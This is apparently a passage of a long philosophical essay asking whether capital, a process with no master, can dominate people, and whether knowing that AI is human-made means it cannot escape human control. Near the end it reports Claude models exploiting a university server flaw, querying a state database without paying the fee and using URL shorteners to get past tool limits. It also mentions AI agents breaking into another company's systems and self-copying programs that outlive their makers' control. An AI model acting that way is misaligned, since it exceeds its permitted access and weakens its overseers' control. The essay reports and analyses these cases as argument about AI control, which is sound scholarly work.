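If capital is a process and not an agent, it is odd to say that it dominates anyone. "Domination" comes from the Latin *dominus*, a master, and a process has no wishes to impose. People who speak of impersonal domination often run three claims together:

- No control: nobody directs the process.
- Constraint: the process makes some of people's options very costly.
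- Domination: people living under the process have the sort of grievance that a slave has against a master.

Each can hold without the others. Nobody controls which first names become popular, but parents can ignore the fashion without penalty. A flooding river constrains everyone who lives beside it without wronging them. The owner of a slave plantation firmly controlled it and dominated everyone who worked there.

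People can lose control of AI without being dominated. Loss of control requires only a strong form of "no control", in which people can't take charge of the systems even if they try. An AI agent that kept copying itself between forgotten servers would be out of control even if it never affected anyone. Domination can also occur while people still control the AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of warehouse workers who can't contest the workloads and penalties an algorithm sets for them. They may well have the slave's kind of grievance, even though their employer can switch the program off.

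Constraint can explain how people lose control of AI, though it is not part of the definition of losing control. If any firm that switched off its AI systems would go bankrupt, firms would keep them on. The reply to the demystifying objection requires only that people are constrained. Whether capital also *dominates* owners or workers affects who has a complaint, and against whom.

### Why republicans compare the market to the weather

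Philip Pettit, the co-author of *Group Agency*, and the political theorist Frank Lovett are neo-republicans, meaning that they have revived a Roman idea of freedom. The term is unrelated to the American party. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) explains that in Roman thought, a slave was unfree no matter how much the master let him do. So one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and she can't control whether he does, whether or not he ever interferes. A worker whose boss can fire her on a whim watches what she says to him, even if he has never fired anybody.

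On this view, only an agent can dominate. Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master". The agent must also be able to choose whether to interfere. *Up Close and Personal*, a paper on domination at work, gives the example of a man forced at gunpoint to act as a jailer. He doesn't dominate his prisoner, because he isn't acting by his own will. Bad weather can ruin a farmer but can't dominate him, because it has no will and domination is a complaint against other people. In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), Pettit suggested that a property system that arose from many people's separate dealings could resemble the natural environment in this respect, reducing people's options without putting them under anyone's will.

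Republicans have a good reason to insist that domination requires an agent. The students in a lecture hall could drive the professor out if they all decided to. If that possibility counted as domination, everyone would dominate everyone, and the word would no longer pick out an injustice. Pettit and List therefore counted only group agents, such as the mill company with its three directors. Lovett adds people who would predictably act together without prior agreement, such as the diners and staff of an expensive restaurant when a homeless man comes in to use the toilet. Customers who stop buying a factory's shirts can together ruin the factory, but they fit neither description, and most of them have never heard of it.

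One weakness of the comparison with weather is that people make markets and legislatures can change them. In *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), the philosopher Waheed Hussain treated markets as systems of governance that need justifying just as states do, although their authority is impersonal. Voters can reasonably ask a government why it allows cheap shirts into the country, but not why it allows rain. Although this makes legislators answerable for the market, it doesn't make the market itself a master.

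### An owner closes his factory

The political theorist Michael Thompson thinks Pettit's account is wrong about the case of a factory owner who has to decide whether to sack his workers and move production abroad. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner employs 200 people to make 500,000 shirts a year at a cost of £9 each. Rivals start manufacturing abroad and the price of shirts falls. He could move production abroad too, which would cut his cost to £7.50 a shirt, including shipping.

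| Price of a shirt | Yearly result if he stays | Yearly result if he moves |
|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | £500,000 profit | £1,250,000 profit |
| £9.20 | £100,000 profit | £850,000 profit |
| £8.50 | £250,000 loss | £500,000 profit |

Thompson argues that economic pressures would probably force the owner to make the move, whatever his character. The workers therefore depend less on him than on the system he operates in, and Pettit is wrong to treat him as a master exercising his will.

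*Up Close and Personal* rejects this argument using the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's view that, roughly, a choice is voluntary if the person has an acceptable alternative, meaning one that wouldn't push her well-being below some minimum. Someone who must work or starve has no such alternative, but the owner has one at £9.20, because he can stay and live on £100,000 a year. The paper adds that even an owner who had to follow profit in every business decision could still harass his staff or interfere with their politics, since neither would cost him much.

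The case is harder at £8.50. If he has £1 million in savings, he can cover his losses for four years, and during that time his workers' jobs depend on whether he is willing to spend it. This is exactly the dependence on one man's will that Pettit describes. Once the money is gone, he can't keep the factory open at these costs and can only decide how to close it.

On Pettit's theory, oddly, the owner dominated his workers most at £10, when he could easily have afforded either to keep them or to close, and he dominates them least when they are about to lose their jobs. A republican can accept this, because not every disaster is a case of domination, but it means that the theory barely applies to what the workers fear most.

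### Is the owner dominated too?

William Clare Roberts, a political theorist, thinks capitalists are dominated along with everyone else. In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), he keeps the republican concern with being at other people's mercy but drops the assumption of a single master. Interviewed by Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination*, he said that capitalists, like workers, rely on the market, and that each person's livelihood depends on the "unpredictable and uncontrollable decisions of many others". The shirt manufacturer may believe that his town needs the factory more than anyone needs slightly cheaper shirts. On Roberts's reading of Marx, that judgement carries about as much weight against the need for profit as a slave's judgement does against a master's orders. The owner also has nowhere to appeal. He could compete by making a better shirt, but that would only put the same pressure on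 somebody else.

This definition may be too broad. A novelist also depends on the unpredictable decisions of strangers, but hardly anyone would say that her readers dominate her. Roberts could answer that the novelist can take another job, whereas most people have no way to live outside the market. That answer applies to the shirt workers, but not to an owner with £1 million.

It is also unclear whether two people can dominate each other at the same time. Andreas Schmidt argued in 2018 that they can, and gave the example of two equally skilled gunslingers, each able to shoot the other at any moment. Callum Zavos MacRae replied in 2024 that the gunslingers are at each other's mercy but neither has a lower status, and that low status is what slaves and the subjects of tyrants complain about. If MacRae is right, two manufacturers who keep undercutting each other do each other harm, but neither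 is dominated.

Nicholas Vrousalis, a philosopher in Rotterdam, is firmer in denying that owners are dominated. He argues in *The Capitalist Cage* (2020) that prison guards, like owners, have to do what their position requires, but that this doesn't make them unfree. He thinks people who say structures dominate have confused the conditions that make domination possible with the people who dominate. In a summary for the blog Justice Everywhere, he allows that guards are "practically constrained", though not in the way prisoners are.

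He seems to be right about this owner, who can sell the business and no longer be affected by the price of shirts. A worker can leave too, but unless she has savings she will need another employer. An owner who had mortgaged his house to buy the machines would be in a position much closer to hers. The reply to the demystifying objection doesn't depend on settling this, since Vrousalis grants that owners are constrained.

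Roberts also told Polychroniou that many twentieth-century socialists objected mainly to capitalism's being out of control, so they came to care more about planning than about giving everyone the power to resist others. He said the command economies they built ended in catastrophe. A ministry that fixed the price of shirts would bring that price back under human control, but it could also have every shirt-maker in the country at its mercy.

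### Why workers need some employer

Pettit has suggested that a well-functioning labour market or a basic income would end employers' domination, because workers could leave at the first sign of abuse. Alex Gourevitch, who studies the "labour republicans" of nineteenth-century America, objects that they would still have to work for somebody. In his view, workers' masters are everyone who owns productive property and is willing to defend that arrangement. *Up Close and Personal* answers that this list would also have to include the think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets, and even workers who uphold property law, although these people help to cause domination without being dominators themselves.

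Vrousalis imagines a woman in a pit and a man who will help her out only at an extortionate price. The man dominates her, but the domination involves only the two of them. Vrousalis then adds a third person, who pushes women, and only women, into pits. He calls this person a *regulator*, a separate role from the dominator's, and argues that regulators make domination structural. Under capitalism the chief regulator is the state, because it enforces the property rights that leave most people needing a wage. Social norms can also be regulators, so his theory has some room for impersonal forces, though not as dominators.

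Owners don't have to conspire to keep their power. Vrousalis compares them to the guards of a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, where a prisoner occasionally escapes through a gap and becomes a guard. The gaps are few, so the guards stay at about 1 per cent of the population, though nobody planned it. Each guard keeps order because it suits him, and none has to intend that they do it together. Guards and prisoners might even elect a warden to improve life for everyone, and the proportions could still stay the same. So Vrousalis thinks domination requires dominators, but they don't need a common plan.

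Vrousalis's prison analogy explains owners' power over workers better than it explains owners' weakness against one another. He assumes that whatever serves the guards as a group also serves each guard. The Staffordshire potters said they wanted a law because this wasn't true of them. Nor is it true of the shirt manufacturers, who would all earn more if none of them cut prices.

No regulator or owner has to threaten the shirt workers to make them look for new jobs. *Mute Compulsion* (Mau, 2023) gives the fullest explanation of why. Mau argues that most theories of power recognise only violence, which acts directly on people's bodies, and ideology, which acts directly on how they think, while economic power acts on their surroundings. His title comes from Marx, who wrote that once capitalism exists, "the mute compulsion of economic relations" usually keeps workers in their place, and force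 is needed only in exceptional cases. When the factory closes, the workers may despise the whole system, but they still need jobs because they have rent to pay and no land to grow food on.

Mau accepts that capitalism always needs force in the background, but he denies that economic power can be reduced to force. A sceptic could object that tenants have to pay rent only because bailiffs stand behind the landlord. The distinction still seems worth keeping, because force plays a different role when a bailiff visits one tenant in a thousand than when an overseer stands behind every slave.

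Need alone doesn't amount to domination, however. A castaway must fish or starve, but nobody dominates him. The shirt workers' position is different because other people own what they would need to support themselves. In Marx's sentence, too, mute compulsion seals "the domination of the capitalist over the worker". Mau also describes a power of value over everyone, capitalists included, but a capitalist usually risks losing a business, while a worker risks losing a home. *Domination and Agency in Capitalism*, a German article on Mau's book, accepts that capital exerts anonymous constraints but argues that a purely structural view is incomplete without an account of what people do.

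### The case for blaming the owners

Other writers on the left think that talk of systems excuses powerful people. In the Substack essay *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 argues that technology billionaires call AI inevitable because they need investors' money, and that AI would be less inevitable without the data, computing power and energy this money buys. On this view, "if we don't develop it, someone else will" is part of the sales pitch. The writer also argues that AI is "fundamentally about power, not technology", that technology has no logic of its own apart from human relations, and that leftists who accept its inevitability are repeating the claims of the powerful. The essay quotes a remark from the newsletter *The Convivial Society* that stories of inevitability give companies "convenient cover".

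The point about fundraising is a good one, since people should be suspicious of a prediction that helps raise the money to make it come true. And identifiable people do make the decisions, including Anthropic's decision to delay its next model.

But showing that an outcome isn't inevitable doesn't show that people are unconstrained. A firm that stops on its own will lose its customers to its rivals, even though a law that stopped the rivals too would remove that threat. Marx would also have agreed that technology has no logic apart from human relations, but he thought those relations themselves ruled people.

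The essay's picture of the world counts against its conclusion. The writer describes recent decades as a return to Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all, and attributes this to the strong pursuing strength. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave fear as another cause. Even people who would be content with modest power have to seek more, because they can't be sure that others will leave them alone. Such a world has many powerful people, but none of them can end the war alone. If every AI company believes that its rivals won't stop, that belief may be enough to keep them all going, even if it started as a sales pitch.

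### Two kinds of rule in one decision

One way to separate personal from impersonal rule is to imagine someone else in charge. If the owner's sister inherited the shirt factory when the price was £8.50, she would probably have to close it too, so that part of the workers' fate is impersonal. But she might give them a year's notice where he gave two weeks, or he might sack the union organisers first and she might not, and those differences are personal. Both kinds of rule are present in the same closure, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

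Bruno Leipold reads Marx in a similar way. According to Spectre's *Marx's Republican Communism*, he argues that Marx's focus moved from the arbitrary power of individuals to arbitrary power that works through property ownership and impersonal market forces. Lichtenstein, in *Adorno, Marx, and abstract domination*, finds the same combination in Theodor Adorno's criticism of the entertainment business. Adorno thought the requirements of production deprived executives of autonomy, along with everyone below them, but he still condemned the executives for taking part. *Structural domination in the labor market* takes a middle position. On this view, the republican definition is too narrow, but any replacement must still include agents, or it may fail to explain how such domination persists.

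A purely personal account of domination has most difficulty with cases in which people give way before anyone has power over them. *Up Close and Personal* mentions the towns that competed to attract a new Amazon headquarters. A town that cuts regulations in the hope of being chosen has no relationship with the company yet. The paper answers that the town is inviting a future dominator, so someone who opposes personal domination already has reason to oppose the conditions that make towns do this. This is a good reason to change the conditions, but it concedes that the towns were under pressure before anyone dominated them.

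The balance between the two kinds of rule varies with how much choice an owner has. At £10 a shirt, he decides most of what happens in the factory, but at £8.50 he decides much less. The pressure of prices is a poor defence for moving at £9.20, because he is giving up a profitable factory for a more profitable one. At £8.50 it is a good defence for closing, but not for giving only two weeks' notice. It is also weaker if he has spent the previous year lobbying against a law that would have bound his rivals too.

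## Whether exposing a system's human origins removes its power

Knowing who made a decision helps settle who should answer for it, as with the shirt manufacturer who gives his workers only two weeks' notice. Supporters of the demystifying objection make the much stronger claim that once people recognise AI as a product of human work, they have no reason to fear that it will escape human control.

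### The objection in its supporters' words

In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that it is a "category error" to regard today's large models as the beginnings of agents with motives of their own. A large language model is a statistical summary of an enormous amount of human writing, from which a computer can generate likely continuations of a text. Farrell and Shalizi compare such models to libraries and languages, and also to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what millions of people know and want into prices and official categories. They had already made much of this case with Alison Gopnik and another colleague in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). That paper explains that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier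 applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026) adds Marx to the argument. Its author seems to be the magazine's managing editor, Geoff Shullenberger, because the piece refers to his article on the social critic Ivan Illich as the author's own. He draws on Georg Lukács, who used *reification* to describe how a relation between people takes on the character of a thing and acquires a "phantom objectivity". Shullenberger thinks language models are a straightforward example, because they are products of social labour but people perceive them as agents on a course of their own, to which everyone else has to submit.

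Shullenberger also has a theory about why people fear superhuman machines in particular. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up", networks might do so together with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or they might become superhuman through biology. Only the first became the standard story. Shullenberger thinks it won because it is "the most fetishized one", in which people's own work confronts them as an independent power.

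A more mundane explanation is that computer programs have improved far more since 1993 than any biological means of raising intelligence. Shullenberger also observes that tech industry leaders believe in the story most passionately, while the public is wary. This is a problem for his account, because Marx traced fetishism to commodity exchange, and the public also buys, sells and works for wages.

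Farrell and Shalizi reject the picture of a superintelligent agent, but they still see reasons to worry. They write that markets and bureaucracies are often indifferent to particular people and sometimes hostile to them. They tentatively bet that a bureaucracy equipped with language models will be harder to control than either its critics or its supporters expect. If their comparison with markets is a good one, it is a reason to take gradual loss of control seriously, because people can't easily direct or stop a market.

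The claim that large models are not agents has held up less well. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that intelligent agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build and revise models of it, and design new goals. They accepted that an artificial system might do all this one day, but thought every existing one was far from it. Companies now run language models inside software that carries out long tasks, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into another company's systems. People gave those agents their task, so the agents might not meet the requirement of designing new goals. But they seem to meet List and Pettit's lower standard, which doesn't depend on where an agent's goals came from. A system can also be hard to stop whether or not it chose its own goals.

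### Appearing "as what they are"

The Marxist version of the objection treats fetishism as an error. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Isaak Rubin described this as the generally accepted reading of Marx. On this reading, Marx had revealed an illusion in which people credit things with properties that come from their own social relations. Rubin argued that this was incomplete, because things in a market economy really do acquire social functions. A loom becomes capital because of the relation between an employer and a weaver, and whoever buys the loom can then step into the employer's role.

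Marx's wording supports Degen. In the section on fetishism, Marx wrote that producers' social relations appear to them "as what they are", a phrase Degen emphasises. According to Marx, they are relations between people that run through things, and social relations between the things themselves.

A knitter who says she lost her job because the price of jumpers fell is blaming a number for something that happened between people. Her complaint is accurate, though it sounds like superstition, because people in her trade affect one another mainly through that number. The arrangement she describes is itself upside down. She would be wrong only if she concluded that jumpers have prices by nature and that people could never organise knitting in any other way.

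Exposing a system's human origins can correct a false belief about it without removing its power. An unemployed knitter who learns where prices come from is still out of work. Marx compared the discovery that labour lies behind value to the chemists' discovery that air is a mixture of gases, which did not change the air. Twenty years earlier, he and Engels had mocked philosophers who thought that exposing an idea was enough to free people from it. In the preface to *The German Ideology*, they invented a "valiant fellow" who believed that people drown only because they are possessed by the idea of gravity.

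Lukács did not think reification was a simple mistake either. Shullenberger quotes him as saying that a man's own labour becomes "something that controls him by virtue of an autonomy alien to man". Here the labour does control the man. Lukács added that an individual can learn the laws of the market and profit from them, but can't change the process by his own activity. A reader who takes Lukács seriously and regards AI as a reified product of labour should therefore expect it to have some power over people.

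Shullenberger may partly agree. In *The Thinker Who Foresaw Pope Leo's Critique of AI*, which Compact published the same week, he wrote that designers build cybernetic systems to "subordinate human users to machinic purposes". The two essays are compatible only if AI can consist of human labour without being under its users' control.

Lukács believed that one kind of understanding could change the thing understood. Workers are part of what capital buys, so if they as a class came to understand the system and acted on that understanding, the system would change. This is the best argument that exposure has power of its own. But the change depends on many people acting together, which an essay about language models can at most help bring about.

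### Degen's two claims

Degen calls the autonomy of AI a fetish, but in the same article he describes capital as an automatic subject that steers people without anyone controlling it. These two claims may be inconsistent.

Degen's case about AI starts from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who said that people keep up the illusion of a freestanding artificial creature by ignoring everyone whose data went into it. Translation software, for example, relies on the work of millions of human translators, most of whom didn't know their work was being used and weren't paid for it. Degen's other example is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small digital tasks for very little money, including tasks that produce training data for AI. Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Degen thinks AI becomes a fetish in the same way commodities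 do, because people can't see the process that connects them to others' work.

But capital is also a human product, as Degen says. If human origins were enough to make AI's autonomy an illusion, they would make capital's autonomy an illusion too, and there would be no "mind control" to explain.

The two claims are compatible if they are about different things. Degen calls the appearance of AI as an "independent proto-consciousness" a fetish, but capital as he describes it has no consciousness either. So he can deny that a machine has a mind and still accept that it might direct people's behaviour, much as capital does. He thinks networked computers already do this. His example is the social media feed, which no editor compiles and which favours whatever keeps users looking at advertisements, because the platforms make their money from advertising.

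His parallel between the two fetishes is less convincing. A price exists only because people keep exchanging things, and they do so, as Marx put it, without knowing what they are doing. By contrast, forgetting the translators may lead someone to imagine that translation software has a mind, but it doesn't make the software translate any better.

An audience that found the man inside the Turk, the chess machine, also found out that the machine couldn't play chess. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, was first trained on positions from games between strong human players. That was public knowledge, and it didn't help Lee. The Turk needed a human player at every move, whereas the people whose games went into AlphaGo had done their part before the match began. Language models are closer to AlphaGo. Companies still need people for some of the work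 on each new version, but the existing models would keep running if every clickworker went on strike.

### Banknotes and worms

A banknote's power lies entirely in what people do with it. On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up about 86 per cent of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People had until the end of the year to deposit them in a bank. After that, notes left in a drawer bought nothing, though the paper and ink had not changed.

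A system can keep its power even when people understand how it works. Most depositors know that their bank lends out most of what they pay in. Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors with £100 each, and £20,000 in its vault. Even if all 1,000 understand this, the bank may stay open for decades. It runs out of cash if more than 200 of them ask for all their money on the same day, and they will do that if each expects the others to. So exposing how the bank works brings it down only if it changes what depositors expect of one another.

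A program that copies itself can spread without anyone's confidence in it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program of this kind, a worm, onto the early internet. It checked each computer for an existing copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer, so he had it install itself one time in seven even when the computer reported a copy. This was so often that computers filled up with copies and became very slow. The usual estimate is that the worm affected perhaps 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network. A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the message reached most people too late, partly because the worm had disrupted the network. Administrators ended the outbreak by working out how the worm spread and closing the security gaps it used.

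No one doubted that a person had written the worm, and Morris knew that he had written it himself. The worm depended on people for electricity, and anyone could unplug a computer. But unplugging a computer acts on the machine, which knowing who wrote the worm does not do.

AI systems can have both kinds of power. A bank might use a program to score loan applicants, and the scores matter only because the staff act on them.

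| | If one person sees through it | If everyone stops going along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | She still needs it to pay her rent | It is a piece of paper |
| Program that scores loan applicants | The bank still turns her down | The program runs, but its scores decide nothing |
| Self-copying program | It keeps spreading | It keeps spreading until someone clears the machines |

Demystifying the loan program could help end its power if it persuaded enough banks, or a regulator, to abandon the scores. For the self-copying program, only the last part of the last cell matters. A company could therefore lose control because it depends on a program that it could easily switch off, or because it can't switch off a program that it no longer wants.

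### What exposure is good for

A court convicted Morris in 1990 and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Tracing the worm to him had not removed it from any computer, but it allowed the court to hold him responsible. Likewise, if a company blames a "rogue" AI agent for a break-in, pointing out who trained the agent, who gave it internet access and who was supposed to be watching it does not stop the agent, but it makes it possible to hold those people responsible.

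Exposure can also show people that things could be otherwise. Degen argues that the fetish hides this by making a historical arrangement look natural. People remake value every day by what they do, so they could in principle do something else. Farrell and colleagues make the more practical point that people had to campaign for the institutions that tamed earlier social technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Deposit insurance works by giving depositors less reason to withdraw their money when others do, even though the bank's vault is as empty as before.

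A third use is to show where a system still depends on people, who can then withhold their work. *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) mentions the Hollywood writers and actors who went on strike in 2023 and won contract limits on the use of AI. The studios already knew that people wrote their scripts, so the writers had more effect by stopping work for nearly five months than they would have had by pointing this out.

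Showing that people built a system doesn't show that they can stop it. We can know which company built a model without knowing whether its engineers can shut down every copy, or whether the company could afford to, given its rivals. Answering the first question requires technical tests, and answering the second requires evidence about competition, similar to the evidence about the potteries.

### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

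Other critics try to explain the fear itself. The best-known attempt is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, partly reprinted in *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022). Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and improves itself until it covers the earth with strawberry fields. He remarks that every technology start-up wishes it could grow exponentially and destroy its competitors in the same way. He concludes that executives who fear such a machine have unconsciously "created a devil in their own image".

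Scott Alexander, who also wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, answered him a few weeks later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018). He accepts that companies resemble a hypothetical superintelligence, but doesn't see how this makes superintelligence unreal. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody infers from this that engineers will never build them. As a psychiatrist, he is also wary of diagnosing projection. He describes people who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, suggest that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are then astonished to learn that he has been abusing the children.

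Chiang's diagnosis also doesn't fit Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky or Stephen Hawking, who shared the fear but never ran a start-up that sought a monopoly. Alexander traces the worry to Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, a writer, and notes that Hawking shared it before most technology billionaires did.

The charge of projection can still matter, because it affects how strongly an executive's fear counts as evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI could escape human control at 10 per cent (an invented figure), and then learns that a well-informed executive fears this.

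| | Chance he is afraid if the danger is real | Chance he is afraid if it isn't | Her estimate after hearing him |
|---|---|---|---|
| His fear responds to the danger | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| His fear is projection | 80% | 80% | 10% |

In the first row, his fear is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises her odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 per cent. In the second row, he would be afraid either way, so she learns nothing from his fear and stays at 10 per cent. Her estimate does not fall to zero, because the 10 per cent came from whatever else she knew about the machines. To lower it below 10 per cent, Chiang would have to show that executives are *more* likely to be afraid when there is no danger.

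Alexander's readers disagreed about whether he had been fair. One commenter, komponisto, thought Chiang's essay was really about capitalism and could count against the danger of AI only if capitalism were harmless, which is the opposite of what Chiang believes. Another objected that Alexander had refuted a bad argument without giving a good one for his own side. That is true of the post itself, though Alexander linked to a longer piece meant to provide one.

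Chiang later made the right kind of argument, one about what AI can do. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports Chiang's doubts about an "intelligence explosion", in which programs keep designing better versions of themselves. Companies have since begun using their models to help develop the next ones. That alone doesn't prove that an explosion will follow, but evidence about how fast such models improve can support or weaken Chiang's doubts in a way that no study of executives' minds could.

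### A will without a willer

Blix and Glimmer have a better theory than projection, because they also explain why people who own no companies find the stories gripping. Nobody seems to want a ruined climate, for example, yet oil wells keep pumping, rather like the enchanted brooms in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The directors of an oil company appear to be in charge, but if they stopped pursuing profit, shareholders would replace them or rivals would take their market. Blix and Glimmer say that an oil well can extract oil as technology but must extract it as capital. They call this drive a "will without a willer", and borrow from the cultural critic Mark Fisher the idea that people find it almost impossible to think about, so they keep looking for someone behind it.

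Language models add a second gap. People who read a sentence automatically ask what its author meant, and the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that they do so even when a program generated the sentence and there was no author. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people imagine a mind behind the text and give that mind the boundless appetite they know from capital. One result is the story of the AI that turns the earth into paper clips. On this reading, the story accurately describes production for profit but wrongly attributes it to an intelligent machine.

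Blix and Glimmer offer this as a suspicion, and it plausibly explains why the story appeals to people. But it doesn't fully support the demystifying critics' case, because on this account a human process can still have a direction that none of the people in it is free to change.

The argument's weak point is a premise about machines. Blix and Glimmer write that capital is the only form in which technology is autonomous today, so people who imagine autonomous machines must be generalising from capital. But Morris's worm made no money for anyone, and it escaped its author's control because he had set one number badly. Some people who fear AI are extrapolating from that kind of failure, in which a program follows its instructions but doesn't do what its author wanted, and which can happen just as easily whether or not the program is profitable.

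Blix and Glimmer also consider the cynical view that fear is a sales technique. On this view, saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, and talk of extinction may distract from more ordinary harms. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a venture capital conference that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Blix and Glimmer reply that salesmanship can't be the full explanation, because it doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell believe the story too. A seller's warning can still be true, though his motive is a reason to look for evidence from someone else.

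### One danger or two

The boldest version of the argument is that capital is a misaligned artificial intelligence that already runs the world. The political theorist Jordan Ecker reaches this conclusion in *Inhuman Intelligence*, a review in Cleveland Review of Books of Beverley Best's *The Automatic Fetish* (2024), which studies the third volume of *Capital*.

Ecker relies on what Best calls Marx's "perceptual physics", an account of how capital looks from different positions inside it. A manufacturer who replaces half his workers with machines sees his costs fall and his profit rise. But in Marx's theory, profit comes only from workers' unpaid hours, so when all manufacturers do the same, they shrink the source of profit for everyone. The manufacturer's view is correct from where he stands, and Best argues that capital could not function if he saw it any other way, since he has to set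 prices and can't do so in units of labour time. Only someone who considers capital as a whole can see this collective effect. Ecker infers that the whole has its own, non-human rationality.

The example depends on the labour theory of value. Slumps have a similar structure and don't depend on that theory, but it is strange to attribute a slump to an intelligence. Best describes a regular pattern that no participant chooses or sees as a whole. Ecker's more cautious claim that capital "resembles an inhuman intelligence" is easier to defend.

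He also thinks that people who worry about misaligned AI must believe that the present world serves human ends. Some of them may, but a person can worry about misaligned AI without believing this, just as a woman who hates her job in a shirt factory can still be afraid of a fire there.

Ecker concludes from this that the threat to humanity "isn't an AI invented in Silicon Valley" but the booms, busts and exploitation of an economy that nobody designed. Nothing in his argument supports the claim about AI, because being directed by one inhuman process doesn't protect people from a second. Abolishing capitalism would not be enough to make dangerous machines safe either, since the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 belonged to the Soviet state rather than to private shareholders.

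A more modest claim is that fear of AI takes attention away from other problems. Farrell and colleagues say that the story of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from real problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this effect in 2025, in three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants who had read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about that threat, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them more. However, the experiments did not measure the use of legislators' time or research money, which are limited in a way that survey answers are not. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil found little political analysis in papers on existential risk, which is better evidence for the claim by Farrell and colleagues, at least for researchers.

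The two dangers may also make each other worse. As another of Alexander's readers pointed out, the most likely builders of a dangerous AI are companies that put money first. A company whose rivals are a month behind has a reason to cut its safety tests from six weeks to two, and it then releases the product with any flaw that the fifth week would have revealed. In that case, people who fear only capitalism and people who fear only AI should both want a law requiring every company to test for six weeks.

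## What carries over from capital to AI systems

The demystifying objection depends on the premise that we can always control what we make. Capital is a counterexample if owners who resist its growth lose their place to owners who don't.

But "we" is ambiguous. Each Staffordshire potter helped to make the market he sold in, and none could control it alone. Parliament could control it to some extent, as the Factory Acts showed. So capital is a counterexample to the premise if "we" means people acting separately, but not clearly one if "we" means everyone acting together. A critic can adopt the second meaning, but then has to explain how everyone would come to act together on AI, and the fact that people built it doesn't show how.

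He can also weaken his claim from "always" to "usually". People control most of what they make, including kettles and bridges, and one counterexample doesn't refute that. But we can infer little about AI from the weaker claim. Even if people could control 999 out of every 1,000 human products, it wouldn't follow that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the exception. Similarly, a walker who meets a bear needs to know about bears, and learns little from the fact that most animals are harmless.

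We can't infer from the existence of capital how likely people are to lose control of AI, so anyone who wants to use capital to do more than refute a claim has to compare it with AI systems in detail.

### Capital and an AI system side by side

| | Capital | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the aim comes from | The circuit M–C–M′, which is worth repeating only if the sum grows | Training and instructions, which can produce an aim nobody intended |
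| What enforces it | Rivals, lenders and courts | Nothing outside the system has to, once it is running |
| Whether it needs human carriers | At every step | To build, power and maintain it, but not for each action |
| How fast it acts | Months or years, as firms copy one another | Often seconds |
| How people can correct it | Laws, taxes, strikes | Retraining, new instructions, limits on access |
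| What stopping it takes | A change in how millions of people make their living | Shutting down every copy, which may be easy or impossible |

The most important difference is that people carry out everything capital requires, and people can refuse. Suppose a mill owner needs 20 employees to help him falsify safety records. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or telling an inspector, there is only about a 12 per cent chance that all 20 will go along with it and keep quiet. An AI agent with access to the records might falsify them alone, so none of those employees would have a chance to object.

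Marx's account explains why employees' ability to refuse orders gives less protection than it seems to. The owner can sack an employee who refuses and hire someone who needs the wage more. Refusal works best when many people refuse together, as strikers do, or when a legislature makes the order illegal. Still, when an order needs people's help, they can strike or blow the whistle. When an AI agent carries out a plan by itself, people can intervene only by limiting what it can access or switching it off.

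AI is in some ways easier to control than capital. Nobody can switch off capital or retrain a market, but a company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it within hours or retrain it. These advantages shrink once thousands of other businesses depend on the model, and they mostly disappear if copies are running on machines the company doesn't own.

AI systems also still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The people who do this work could in principle refuse, much as the cotton spinners could, but their refusals would take effect at very different speeds. Cutting the power would stop a model at once, while a halt in chip production would leave existing data centres running for years. Someone also has to be willing to cut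 the power, which is a hard decision if a hospital is using the same data centre.

The comparison with capital therefore works fairly well for gradual loss of control, in which companies hand decisions to AI systems under pressure from their rivals. It is a poor model of a single system that pursues its own plan, because the pressures that constrain capital's carriers play no role in that scenario.

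### A failure that needs no market

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that one case involved a software flaw on a university's server, and that in another Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Claude also used URL shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

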